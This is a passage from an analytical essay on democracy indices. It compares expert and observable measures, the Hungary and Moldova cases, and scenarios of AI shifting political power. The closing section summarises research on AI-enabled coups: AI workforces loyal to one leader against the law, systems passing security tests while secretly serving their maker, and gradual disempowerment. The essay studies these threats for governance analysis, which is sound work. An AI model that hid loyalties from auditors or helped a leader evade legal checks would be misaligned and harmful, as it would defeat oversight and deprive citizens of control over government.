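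Other projects use these classifications as source data. International IDEA is an intergovernmental organisation that publishes its own democracy indices. Its *GSoD Indices Codebook v10* (2026) lists among its sources the Lexical Index and a dataset by Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode that builds on Cheibub and colleagues' categories.

### Predicting expert scores from facts

Fixed rules lose most of the detail in expert scores. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), tried to keep the detail while removing any recent change in experts' standards. They call their method observable-to-subjective score mapping, and it has three steps:

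1. They collected 26 observable indicators for 167 countries, such as the largest parties' shares of votes and seats, changes of government, suffrage, and whether several parties compete.
2. They trained a statistical model to predict each country's democracy score from these indicators, using only years before 2000.
3. They gave the model the indicators for 2000 to 2022 and compared its predictions with the scores that countries actually received.

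The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts country-years by a series of questions, such as whether several parties compete and whether the largest one holds over 60% of the seats. It then predicts the average score of the pre-2000 country-years with the same answers.

Weitzel and colleagues did this separately for V-Dem's EDI, Polity and Freedom House. The table gives world averages, with all three indices on a scale from 0 to 1. Polity's actual scores end in 2018.

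| Year | EDI | Predicted EDI | Polity | Predicted Polity | Freedom House | Predicted Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | – | 0.688 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

The predictions fit Polity closely, and they fit the EDI closely until about 2012. The actual EDI then fell by 0.037 over ten years. The predicted EDI kept rising until 2017 and then fell by only 0.011 by 2022, ending the decade slightly higher than it began. Weitzel and colleagues stress that nearly all the actual values lie within the predictions' margin of error. They conclude that democracy has declined slightly since 2018 and suggest that "stasis" might describe the period better than backsliding.

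They name ten countries where the prediction is clearly more optimistic than the EDI, including Turkey, India, Hungary and Thailand, and think these probably account for the gap in the world average. Experts may have been too pessimistic about these countries, or the model may not capture changes that do not appear in election results. The crackdowns of 2013 and 2016 make the second explanation more likely for Turkey.

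The gap for Freedom House is much larger and opens after 2005. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions, began publishing more detailed scores and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that these changes, rather than events in the world, caused the gap. When they trained the model only on years before 1988, its predictions diverged from Freedom House's scores in the early 1990s, soon after the survey's founder, Raymond Gastil, had left. They call Freedom House "probably not a reliable instrument for measuring changes in democracy over time". This criticism is serious because both breaks coincide with changes in procedure, but an improved procedure would also cause a break.

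A model trained mainly on a century of democratic progress might be able to predict only more progress. To test this, Weitzel and colleagues trained the model on earlier periods of democratic growth and used it to predict the years that followed. It correctly predicted the declines between the world wars and in the 1970s. The results hardly changed when they ended the training period in 2005 or 2010 instead of 2000, or when they left out the most influential indicators one at a time.

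### Whether the experts' bias carries over

The model learns from expert scores, so it also learns some of the experts' errors. A constant error would carry into every prediction without affecting the trend. If experts instead became 0.05 harsher after 2010, their scores would drop by 0.05 while the predictions stayed level. The method therefore removes the kind of bias Little and Meng suspect.

A bias towards certain kinds of country could still distort the trend. If experts before 2000 had rated countries with one dominant party too generously, and such countries later became more common, the predicted world average would be too high.

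Weitzel and colleagues regard the pre-2000 scores as free from recent pessimism. This is true of Freedom House, which scored those years at the time, but not quite of V-Dem. V-Dem's founders were still proposing it in 2011, so its experts rated the twentieth century when articles about backsliding were already common. This probably has little effect on the predicted trend, because uniformly harsher old ratings would lower all the predictions together.

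A more serious problem is that the relationship between elections and the rest of democracy may have changed. Before 2000, governments that controlled the press usually won by large margins, so the model could treat those margins as a sign of press control. If leaders have since learned to control the press while winning only narrowly, the model will overrate their countries. Weitzel and colleagues reply, much as Little and Meng do, that press restrictions ought to help the governing party at the next election, and they question how much the restrictions matter if they do not help. This reply again assumes that the people gaining power are candidates.

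The model would predict the same score for two countries with identical election results, even if a company's AI systems made most of the government's decisions in one of them. If experts lowered their ratings for that country, researchers could use the gap between those ratings and the prediction to decide where to investigate, but not to determine whether the experts were right.

### Recording events

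A machine-made index can also draw on what people write about a country. *Using NLP to measure democracy* (Marzagão 2015) scored all independent countries from 1993 to 2012 using 42 million news articles from 6,043 sources. Here too a computer learns from examples with known scores, and users can choose different examples to see how the results change. But a surge in reporting about democratic decline could lower these scores, just as it might influence experts.

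The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset lists individual events rather than scoring countries. Each entry gives the event's date, a description, the people responsible and the target. Version 7 contains 22,507 events in 152 countries between 2000 and 2023, according to its codebook, the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset* (2025). The events come from case studies by university students and from Freedom House's annual country reports. Coders assign each event to one of four types and then to a narrower category.

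| Type | Meaning | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Often comes before erosion | 34 | Verbal attacks on courts, media bias, polarization |
| Symptom | Erosion itself | 21 | Less independent courts, looser term limits, media repression |
| Resistance | Counteracts erosion | 17 | Court rulings against the executive, nonviolent protest |
| Destabilizing event | Undermines an autocratic government | 11 | Infighting among the elite, coups |

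Coders often confuse precursors with symptoms, so under the codebook they must check whether an action was rhetorical or institutional. In June 2017, Donald Trump used social media to attack the courts that had blocked his travel ban. This counts as a precursor because the courts' powers did not change. A president adding loyal judges to a court counts as a symptom. Coders apply this rule even though scholars still disagree about whether words alone can be democratic erosion.

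In the summer of 2025, trained coders reviewed every entry, corrected mistakes and merged duplicates. They mark an event as "unconfirmed" if they cannot find a reliable source for it. According to Baron and colleagues, 93% of events in version 6 had a source. Such a review improves existing entries, but it cannot add events that neither the students nor Freedom House wrote about.

### Why event counts mislead

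Baron and colleagues, who helped create the dataset, advise against comparing countries by their total number of events. A successful coup and a crackdown on a single protest each count as one event. A high total may also come from a country that is equally undemocratic every year, rather than one that is becoming less democratic.

Counts also depend on reporting, so attacks that journalists are too frightened to write about may never enter the dataset. Changes in the dataset's own sources matter even more. Nearly three quarters of the events in version 7 are new (version 6 had 5,985), mainly because coders went through Freedom House's reports for the first time, which would have raised the count even if no government had behaved worse.

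The dataset is also a poor check on Freedom House's scores, because the same analysts supply the scores and most of the events. If coders add Freedom House's latest reports, which are abridged, to a future version, the number of events could fall just because the reports are shorter.

Event data can help explain why two measures of the same country disagree. In Brazil, V-Dem's score fell sharply from 2016 and by 2020 was at its lowest since 2000, while Little and Meng's observable index was at its highest. The number of recorded events jumped in 2018, when Jair Bolsonaro was running for president. He often attacked democratic institutions in speeches but seldom followed through, so Baron and colleagues conclude that V-Dem's experts probably overstated the decline.

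This conclusion is less secure than the one they drew about Turkey, where they blamed the observable indicators. V-Dem's score for Brazil began to fall two years before Bolsonaro's election, so his speeches cannot explain the whole decline. The violence after his defeat in 2022 also suggests that the speeches were not harmless. The events show what experts may have reacted to, but someone still has to decide how much a threat matters if nobody carries it out.

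### What "objective" means

Cheibub and colleagues claim that their coding "involves no subjectivity". This is nearly true once the rules are set, because two coders should agree on whether a governing party has lost an election. But setting the rules required judgment, since the researchers had to decide that mistaking a democracy for a dictatorship was better than the reverse. Boix and colleagues likewise chose to require that half of adult men have the right to vote, partly because requiring it for all men would have left only a handful of democracies before the First World War.

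The philosopher Sharon Crasnow examined the dispute about expert ratings in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025). She separates three things that people may mean by "objective":

- agent objectivity: the people who measure are detached and unbiased;
- methodological objectivity: the procedure is reliable;
- ontological objectivity: the result is right about the thing it describes.

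Little and Meng worry mainly about bias among V-Dem's experts. V-Dem responds with methods such as its measurement model and vignettes. But users need an accurate measure of democracy, which neither unbiased experts nor a reliable procedure can guarantee.

Without an agreed definition of democracy, researchers have no agreed standard for checking a measure of it. Crasnow compares the problem to the history of the thermometer, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes it. Scientists began with the sensation of heat, which varies from person to person. They built instruments that roughly matched it, then used the instruments to correct and refine their idea of temperature. Researchers can similarly begin with imperfect theories of democracy, build measures from them, and revise both as they learn more.

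On this view, which Crasnow calls coherence objectivity, a measure is objective if it fits with theory, other evidence and successful practical use. For example, political scientists have found that democracies do not go to war with each other. If a new measure implied that they often do, its makers would need to give other political scientists a convincing explanation.

Cheibub and colleagues would probably object that researchers should not choose a measure because it supports an accepted finding. They define democracy narrowly so that its connections with peace, equality or a free press remain open questions. Evidence can also be coherent because its sources share a mistake. If experts, journalists and scholars had all become too pessimistic, their ratings, articles and theories would still agree. Crasnow does not claim that her account vindicates V-Dem or settles whether democracy has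 declined.

Her argument that choosing what to count always involves judgment, including value judgments, is stronger. The choice can also have political consequences. At a conference panel in 2023, a participant pointed out that autocratic rulers had cited Little and Meng's work as evidence that critics exaggerate backsliding. This does not make the work wrong, but those rulers evidently had an interest in which facts researchers counted.

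In 1996, Alvarez and colleagues defined the chief executive as the person who formally holds the office, and expressly excluded strongmen who rule from behind the scenes. For AI, this may be the most important choice. In the later article, Cheibub and colleagues acknowledge that people with guns or capital constrain every government, but they do not let this affect the classification. If the owners of an AI company effectively ran a country with an elected president, any two coders would agree that the president was its chief executive. To take the owners into account, coders would have to judge who really makes the decisions, which the rules are designed to avoid.

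## How the indices handled Hungary and Moldova

In the 2010s, a few people gained control of much of the state in both Hungary and Moldova, although parliaments and courts kept working and several parties contested every election. Viktor Orbán did this as Hungary's prime minister, largely by passing laws. Vladimir Plahotniuc, one of Moldova's richest men, was never president or prime minister, but many journalists and foreign officials describe him as the person who ran the country. V-Dem and Freedom House recorded a large decline in Hungary's scores. Moldova's Freedom House score moved by only a few points, and it rose in the year when Plahotniuc's party took control of the government.

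### Hungary after 2010

In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its junior partner won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. They soon created a media council, dominated by the ruling party, that could impose large fines on broadcasters, newspapers and websites. Filippov (2020), writing for Freedom House, describes how they then adopted a new constitution, rewrote the rules on elections and campaign finance, and captured the public media. They won two-thirds majorities again in 2014 and 2018. Freedom House reports that opposition-led municipalities faced threats of losing funding before elections.

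The table gives the scores that Freedom House and the EIU published for selected years.

| Year covered | Freedom in the World (0 to 100) | EIU (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 90 | 7.21 |
| 2011 | 88 | 7.04 |
| 2017 | 72 | 6.64 |
| 2018 | 70 | 6.63 |
| 2019 | 70 | 6.63 |
| 2020 | 69 | 6.56 |
| 2021 | 69 | 6.50 |
| 2022 | 66 | 6.64 |
| 2023 | 65 | 6.72 |
| 2024 | 65 | 6.51 |
| 2025 | 65 | 6.58 |

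The first two Freedom House totals are inferred from later news reports. The Brussels Times' *Hungary only EU member state ranked as partly free* gave Hungary's score as 70, a loss of 20 points since the 2010 election. bne IntelliNews' *Hungary remains "partly free" in latest Freedom House report* (2022) gave it as 69, a loss of 19 points over ten years.

Freedom House's analysts noticed the change in Hungary at once but took years to lower its score by much. They added a downward arrow to the country's entry for 2010, citing the media council and other efforts to control independent institutions. Both ratings stayed at 1, the best possible. The long slide in points seems to have started with the events of 2014, since Budapest Business Journal's *‘Partly Free’* counts five consecutive years of decline up to the 2019 edition. In that edition, eight years after the arrow, Hungary became the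 first European Union member to lose its Free status.

The date of that downgrade depended partly on Freedom House's cutoffs. Its *Hungary* entry for 2019 gives 27 points for political rights and 43 for civil liberties, which convert to a rating of 3 in each category. With one more point for civil liberties, that rating would have been 2 and Hungary would have stayed Free.

The EIU lowered Hungary's score in 2011 and did not raise it until 2022. But the score fell by only 0.63 from 2010 to 2025, or about 6% of the scale, and Hungary remained a "flawed democracy" throughout. The score had already dropped by 0.32 between 2006 and 2010, so the decline began before Orbán took office.

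V-Dem's LDI for Hungary fell from 0.65 in 2010 to 0.32 in 2024, according to figures compiled by Johan Norberg of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, and reported in Hvylya's *Cato study maps how Hungary dropped to last place*. Most of the fall probably came by 2020, since PolitPro, whose figures appear to be V-Dem's multiplied by 100, gives 69 for 2010, 37 for 2020 and 33 for 2025. These figures cannot show when V-Dem's experts first noticed the change, because V-Dem recalculates every year's score in each edition.

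Polity's coders gave Hungary the maximum score of +10 every year until the data stopped in 2018. Hungary still chose its leaders in competitive elections, and its parliament still had the legal power to stop the prime minister. Polity's components could not reflect that the prime minister's own party held enough seats in parliament to rewrite the constitution.

Hungary's score therefore fell by 33% of the scale on V-Dem's index, about 25% on Freedom House's and 6 or 7% on the EIU's, and did not fall on Polity's. Freedom House's score for Hungary fell three quarters as far as V-Dem's, but over fourteen years. Its score for the United States in 2025 fell only a sixth as far as V-Dem's. Freedom House's method seems able to register a large change of this kind if the change lasts long enough for analysts to deduct a point or two at a time.

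### The Hungarian election of 2026

In April 2026 Orbán lost to Tisza, a party led by the former government insider Péter Magyar, and conceded on election night (National Herald, *Hungary elections*). Tisza won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a leaflet by democracy campaigners. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 36.7% and 52 seats. The campaigners also judge that Orbán's AI-generated propaganda failed to persuade voters.

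The result supports Little and Meng's view that election results show whether leaders have entrenched themselves. After sixteen years of control over the media and the electoral rules, Orbán lost by nearly 19 points and left office. His defeat also makes V-Dem's LDI score of 0.32 look rather low, since it put Hungary level with Kuwait, where voters cannot replace the hereditary emir. Cheibub and colleagues' alternation rule now retroactively classifies Hungary under Orbán as a democracy, at least back to the last major change in its electoral rules.

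But an incumbent can lose an unfair election. If friendly media and public money added 10 points to Fidesz's margin in 2026, Tisza would have led by almost 29 points in a fair contest, enough to win anyway. The same advantage would have kept Orbán in power in a year when the opposition would otherwise have led by 5 points. His defeat shows that his advantage was smaller than the lead Tisza would have had in a fair contest in 2026, but it is weak evidence of how fair the elections of 2014 and 2018 were.

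Later events indicate that the experts who lowered Hungary's scores were rating a real problem, one that a change of government did not remove by itself. D-Hub's leaflet describes how Tisza used its two-thirds majority to reshape the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the media, sometimes controversially. With a narrow majority, it would have governed alongside many of Fidesz's appointees and under laws it could not change.

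Little and Meng's observable index would register the election very differently. The incumbent-loss component would rise from 0 to 1 and the time-in-office component from 0.2 to 1, while the seat component would fall slightly because Tisza won more seats than Fidesz had. By their formula, Hungary's score would rise by about 0.15 as soon as the government changed, before any changes to the courts or television stations. This illustrates why Little and Meng do not intend the index for single countries.

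V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU have not yet scored 2026. Their experts will have to decide whether a new majority that removes the judges its predecessor appointed is repairing judicial independence or weakening it. V-Dem's experts may also revise their old ratings now that they know Orbán could lose, which could make Hungary's published decline after 2010 smaller.

### Who ran Moldova

Plahotniuc led or helped lead the Democratic Party of Moldova, sat in parliament for several periods and was its first deputy speaker from 2010 to 2013. In January 2016 the president refused to nominate him for prime minister because of doubts about his integrity. He had no seat in parliament from July 2015 until March 2019. Yet Sukhov writes in *Moldova's former most powerful person sentenced to 19 years in jail* that Plahotniuc effectively controlled the government, parliament, police and courts from 2013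 to 2019.

Much of the evidence about Plahotniuc comes from governments and journalists after he lost power. He fled in June 2019, when his party failed to form a government. In 2022 the United States sanctioned him for alleged corruption and accused him of using law enforcement against political and business rivals and of meddling in elections (WTOP News, *A Moldovan oligarch and ex-opposition leader gets a 19-year sentence*, 2026). A court convicted him in April 2026 of fraud, money laundering and organizing a criminal group (RFE/RL, *Moldovan Oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc Sentenced To 19 Years In Prison*). That case concerned the theft of about $1 billion from three banks in 2014, so the verdict does not establish that he controlled the state. He denies the charges and calls the case political. His appeal was due to begin in October (Timpul.md, *Dosarul „Frauda bancară”*, 2026). In November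 the European Union's highest court upheld the annulment of sanctions imposed on him in 2023, but he remains on an updated sanctions list (The Insider, *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc*, 2026).

Some observers described Plahotniuc's power while he still had it. Freedom House's *NIT2017 Moldova* (2017) reported that the Democratic Party under him had consolidated its control over governing institutions at the start of 2016. The report is part of *Nations in Transit*, a separate Freedom House survey of formerly communist countries. At the time, the survey's ratings ran from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and the overall score was the average of seven category ratings.

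### Moldova's scores under Plahotniuc

| Year covered | Freedom in the World (0 to 100) | Nations in Transit (7 is worst) | EIU (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 63 | 4.86 | 6.32 |
| 2015 | 60 | 4.89 | 6.35 |
| 2016 | 62 | 4.93 | 6.01 |
| 2017 | 61 | 4.93 | 5.94 |
| 2018 | 58 | – | 5.85 |
| 2019 | 60 | – | 5.75 |

In 2016, the year of the takeover, Freedom House raised Moldova's score by 2 points, while the EIU lowered its own score for the country by 0.34. Freedom House had taken off 3 points for political rights in 2015, and its entry for that year describes revelations about the bank theft, mass protests and parties that could not form a government. By the end of 2016 Moldova had a government and had held a presidential election, and Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2017* (2017) mentions its "regular, credible elections". Analysts quite likely rewarded the end of the deadlock,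 even though it left the Democratic Party in control.

The EIU's score was almost flat from 2010 to 2015. It then fell in the same year as the takeover of the government, about three years after the date Sukhov gives for the start of Plahotniuc's dominance. In 2017 the EIU reclassified Moldova as a "hybrid regime". Without the EIU's individual answers, outsiders cannot tell whether Plahotniuc's influence caused the fall. The score kept falling in 2019, when he fled, and did not recover until 2021. By 2025 it was back at 5.86, very close to its 2018 level, although Plahotniuc, who was said to have run the country in 2018, was now in a Moldovan prison awaiting trial.

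In its Moldova entry for 2017, Freedom House discussed Plahotniuc and unelected business elites under the question of whether elected leaders determine policy. It still scored that question 3 out of 4, judging that elected leaders were mostly in charge. The other two questions on how government functions, which cover corruption and openness, received only 2 out of 8 between them.

If the analysts had given the lowest score, 0, on the question of who determines policy, Moldova's total would have dropped only from 61 to 58, and the country would still have been rated Partly Free.

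Moldova's total score dropped to 58 a year later. In June 2018 the country's Supreme Court annulled the election of a reformist as mayor of the capital, Chișinău. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2019* (2019) lists the ruling first among the year's key developments. After Plahotniuc left, the score rose by 2 points, both for political rights.

*Nations in Transit* should have been better able to detect this, since it rates governance, courts, corruption and the media separately. In Freedom House's *NiT2018 Moldova* (2018), the ratings for national governance and corruption each worsened by 0.25 for 2015, as did the judiciary rating for 2016. The elections rating stayed the same throughout. Gotișan (2018), in *Nations in Transit 2018*, wrote that democracy had continued on a "negative trajectory" during 2017, but no rating changed that year.

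These ratings were already poor before Plahotniuc became dominant. The corruption rating was 6.00 in the 2009 to 2012 editions, improved slightly, and returned to 6.00 in 2016. The overall score was 4.93 in the 2017 and 2018 editions, slightly better than the 4.96 in the 2011 edition. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Moldova was about as democratic as it had been six or seven years earlier.

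For the same reason as in Hungary, V-Dem's current estimates cannot show how quickly its experts noticed what was happening in Moldova. Polity has no component that measures a businessman's influence over a government in which he holds no post.

### Which questions caught informal power

The indices' media questions captured Orbán's methods but hardly any of Plahotniuc's. Hungary's media council was established by law, and Freedom House flagged it within a year. IPN's *Trust in the media has been dropping, Freedom House*, citing the 2017 edition of *Nations in Transit*, reports that politicians and people close to parties owned over 80% of Moldova's television stations. Yet the country's media rating stayed at 5.00 from 2012 to 2018. Freedom House's separate press freedom score for Moldova worsened by only one point out of 100 in its 2016 report, according to Moldova.org's *Freedom House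 report*. Rival oligarchs were using their stations to fight for dominance, so analysts may have seen some variety in the media even though it had little independence.

Questions about oversight in practice did somewhat better. The ratings for governance and the judiciary both worsened within about three years of 2013, but by the smallest steps the analysts used. The question about whether elected leaders determine policy was the most relevant to who ran Moldova, but its scores barely reflected Plahotniuc's control, partly because his party did hold elected office. An analyst could reasonably answer that elected politicians were making the decisions, even if one man outside parliament was telling them what to decide.

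Freedom House made its larger deductions in Moldova in years with an obvious public event, as its procedure would suggest. There was a banking scandal and a political deadlock in 2015, and a court annulled an election in 2018. Plahotniuc's influence was easiest to score when the court overturned the voters' choice. Analysts had much less to point to while parliament, ministers and judges did what he wanted without a public conflict.

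Freedom House's analysts named Plahotniuc in print while he was at the height of his power, so lack of information does not explain the small changes in the scores. The analysts described the problem but took off few points for it. Researchers who downloaded only the scores would have missed the country reports' account of who was thought to run Moldova.

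## How AI could shift power while formal institutions stay in place

Vladimir Plahotniuc, the businessman said to have run Moldova, relied on ministers, judges and members of parliament to carry out his wishes. Even rulers with full legal authority depend on other people's cooperation. If AI systems could do those people's work, a country might keep its elections, courts and parliament while its rulers had less reason to heed them.

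### Why rulers need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build this argument in six steps:

1. Large systems such as the economy and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
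3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape regulation.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

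People have implicit influence over a state mainly as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that needing people's cooperation pushed states to become more responsive to them.

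Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing it or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the order gets through quietly only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If AI systems that never do either replace 17 of the officials, it gets through quietly 73% of the time (0.9³), even though it is still illegal.

A state can need its people and still be undemocratic. The Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers for decades but did not let voters replace its leaders. The argument is more convincing if it treats the state's need for people as one of several supports for democracy. The dispute is then over how much democracy would weaken without that support.

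Kulveit and colleagues do not think anyone has to plan the change, because governments and firms could hand work to AI simply to save money or keep up with rivals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by contrast, is about leaders who want more power. The report describes three ways in which very advanced AI could help them:

- an AI workforce could be loyal to one leader, in the sense that it follows that person's instructions even against the law;
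- AI systems could pass security tests while secretly serving someone else, such as the head of the company that made them;
- a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

In the report's worst cases, a leader dissolves the legislature or surrounds the White House with robots, which every index would register. It is harder to tell what has happened if power shifts and nobody stages a coup. This could happen in at least three ways:

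- **Scenario A:** a head of government replaces officials' discretion with AI systems that answer to the leader.
- **Scenario B:** a private firm's AI drafts, filters or decides policy for elected bodies.
- **Scenario C:** the state comes to depend less on its citizens' labour, taxes and military service.

### Scenario A: a leader replaces officials with AI

Forethought imagines a popular president who puts AI systems throughout the executive branch. These systems prioritize the president's directives and check only minimally whether they are legal. Journalists protest and officials resign, but the courts allow the plan. The president still has to face elections, and the agencies keep the same legal duties and apply the same laws.

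Leaders have good reasons to want such systems, which could work faster than officials and would not take bribes. But the president would no longer need officials to agree, which matters most in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

Cheap AI labour would also let a government use powers it already has but lacks the staff to exercise. Suppose most firms break some minor tax rule, and the tax office has only enough inspectors to check one firm in fifty. With AI, it could check them all and prosecute only the offenders that fund the opposition. Every defendant would be guilty, so a judge looking at one case at a time would find nothing wrong with the prosecution.

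AI would not necessarily be more obedient than officials. Forethought expects pressure to make government AI systems follow the law, and a system that did so reliably might refuse illegal orders more often than a frightened official would. It is much less clear what the system should do if a president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

In a 2024 survey cited in *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local employees said they used an AI application daily or several times a week. But an official who drafts a letter with AI can still refuse to send it. And the Trump administration weakened internal oversight in 2025 by firing inspectors general, which does not require AI.

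A police programme in Florida came somewhat closer to scenario A, although no head of government was involved. According to the Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me*, an algorithm flagged residents as likely to commit crimes, and officers visited them and fined them for things like overgrown grass. A former officer told the *Tampa Bay Times* that the aim was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". The software picked the targets, but the police needed officers to harass them, and those officers could tell the press. If AI had issued the fines as well, fewer people could have told the press.

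These examples show that governments use AI, and sometimes abuse it, but none involves a system that puts a leader above the law. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three of its risk factors required AI much more advanced than what existed then. AI has improved considerably since, so that assessment is a poor guide to how far away such systems are now.

### Scenario B: a firm's AI shapes policy

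In scenario B, parliament still debates and votes, ministers still sign decisions, and the firm is legally just a supplier. The shift in power happens before the vote, when politicians consult AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to ask which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

An agency might start using AI to filter public submissions because it has no other way to handle the volume. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, that AI makes it almost effortless to write comments, appeals and complaints, which agencies often have a duty to process. If 50,000 comments arrive and the staff can read 1,000, the agency may let AI sort them. Everyone keeps the right to comment, but whoever designs the sorting influences which comments officials read.

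The firm can also influence policy without trying to. AI developers decide what their models refuse to do and how the models treat disputed subjects, and a government that buys a model also gets these choices. Officials may not notice that the model's advice leans in one direction, though they would notice a threat to cut off the service. Governments can often adjust a model, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect the developer's choices to matter most where officials lack the skills or the mandate to change them.

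Legislators can rely on an AI supplier without being ruled by it, just as they have long used drafts written by civil servants and lobbyists. A firm gains real power only if legislators can no longer judge or change what its AI produces, or cannot get the work done any other way. Governments could avoid this by switching between suppliers or running openly available models themselves, but many lack the hardware and expertise to do so.

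Parts of scenario B already exist. Some American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether people will reoffend, to inform sentencing and parole, though judges still make the final decisions. German researchers cited by the Stimson Center found that it favours jail over bail for defendants awaiting trial, because it gives more weight to preventing new offences than to avoiding unnecessary detention. That weighting is a political choice, built into software that outsiders cannot inspect. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged this opacity but rejected a legal challenge to the program.

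There is less evidence of such influence on elected bodies. Engaged California, a state programme that asks residents for their views on policy, uses the AI model Claude and other tools to analyse the answers, according to George and Klaus. State staff and outside specialists built the programme together, so AI helps officials read the answers but does not make policy. The public may not notice if AI's role changes. In a 2025 survey of Californians, 4% said AI had significantly improved their access to public services and 37% said they did not know.

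### Scenario C: the state needs its citizens less

The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. They need little tax from their citizens and can use the income to keep elites and the army loyal. Political scientists have often found that such governments are less accountable. Kulveit et al. and Forethought both expect something similar if governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies.

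The comparison has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so a state with strong institutions can keep them after becoming rich from natural resources. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, whereas in scenario C citizens' work would lose much of its value.

A general strike shows what citizens could lose. In a standard economic model of production,

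output = K^(1 − a) × L^a

where L is labour, K is capital, including AI, and a is labour's share of national income. If labour's share is 60% and half the workers stop, output falls by 1 − 0.5^0.6, or 34%. If AI does most of the work and labour's share is only 10%, the same strike lowers output by 7%. Workers have the same right to strike in both cases, but in the second the government can afford to wait.

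Laws on voting, taxes and protest could also stay the same while citizens became less able to pressure the government. A government with autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers, who might refuse orders. It could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make citizens dependent on the state as it stopped needing them.

The broadest measures do not yet show Scenario C beginning. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of the American economy has stayed around 60% for over a century. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous military systems as "largely developmental". George and Klaus cite a World Economic Forum projection that AI will displace 92 million jobs by 2030, but the Forum also expects 170 million new ones.

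Rising wages would not rule the scenario out, however. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

### Would institutions adapt?

Societies adapted to the printing press and the internet, and they may adapt to AI. A lawsuit ended the Florida programme in 2024, and American states are passing laws on automated decisions. This objection is strongest against scenarios A and B, because a court or parliament can ban a particular system or demand to know how it works. But the Florida programme ended four years after the newspaper's investigation, and the Stimson Center reports that similar technologies are spreading elsewhere.

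In scenario C, there is no single system to ban. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that people who lost one kind of power have often used another to win it back. For example, when economic elites captured political institutions, the threat of unrest could restore the balance. But AI might weaken citizens' economic, military, political and ideological power at the same time.

### Can voters still remove leaders?

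The leader in scenario A can lose an election, as Viktor Orbán did in 2026. If the AI systems obey whoever holds the office, the winner takes control of them, but if they obey the defeated leader personally, that leader might use them to stay in power. Voters may also choose not to remove the leader. The Stimson Center cites research showing that American voters do not punish anti-democratic acts at the polls, even acts they oppose.

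Elections are a weaker safeguard in scenario B, because a new government may keep the old one's supplier. In scenario C, elections are probably the best answer to the dependence argument, since politicians still need votes even if the state does not need taxpayers. But a government that no longer feared strikes or disobedient soldiers would have less to lose by ignoring an election result.

### Could AI strengthen oversight?

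AI can also help citizens influence governments. In 2024, Taiwan asked 447 randomly selected citizens to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. They met in 44 online groups, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that several parties supported the resulting law and that such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. AI could also help a small parliamentary staff read thousands of contracts or search for patterns in prosecutions, such as prosecutions of firms that fund the opposition.

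This objection applies mainly to scenarios A and B, and its strength depends on which AI systems each party has. Forethought warns that auditors with weaker AI than the company they inspect might miss a secret loyalty, and it recommends giving legislatures access to powerful systems too. In scenario B, a parliament would learn little from checking a firm's AI with another of that firm's products.

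### What if the economic premises are wrong?

AI may make most workers more productive without replacing them, or people may keep doing some tasks the economy cannot do without. Either outcome would undermine scenario C, which requires human labour to lose much of its value across the economy. Scenario A requires AI to replace only certain officials, but it must do their jobs well enough for the government to keep working. These outcomes would hardly affect scenario B, because a firm can influence policy through a system that only drafts and sorts documents.

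### Would anyone notice?

Sahoo (2026) claims in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people would not notice their loss of power until it was irreversible. In the paper's simulation, the decline in people's ability to govern becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. The simulation describes a hypothetical future, so these figures are not evidence about real governments.

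Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice the change and stop it. They mainly argue that people might fail to stop it, because companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This is a good reason to doubt that people would act in time, but not to doubt that they would notice.

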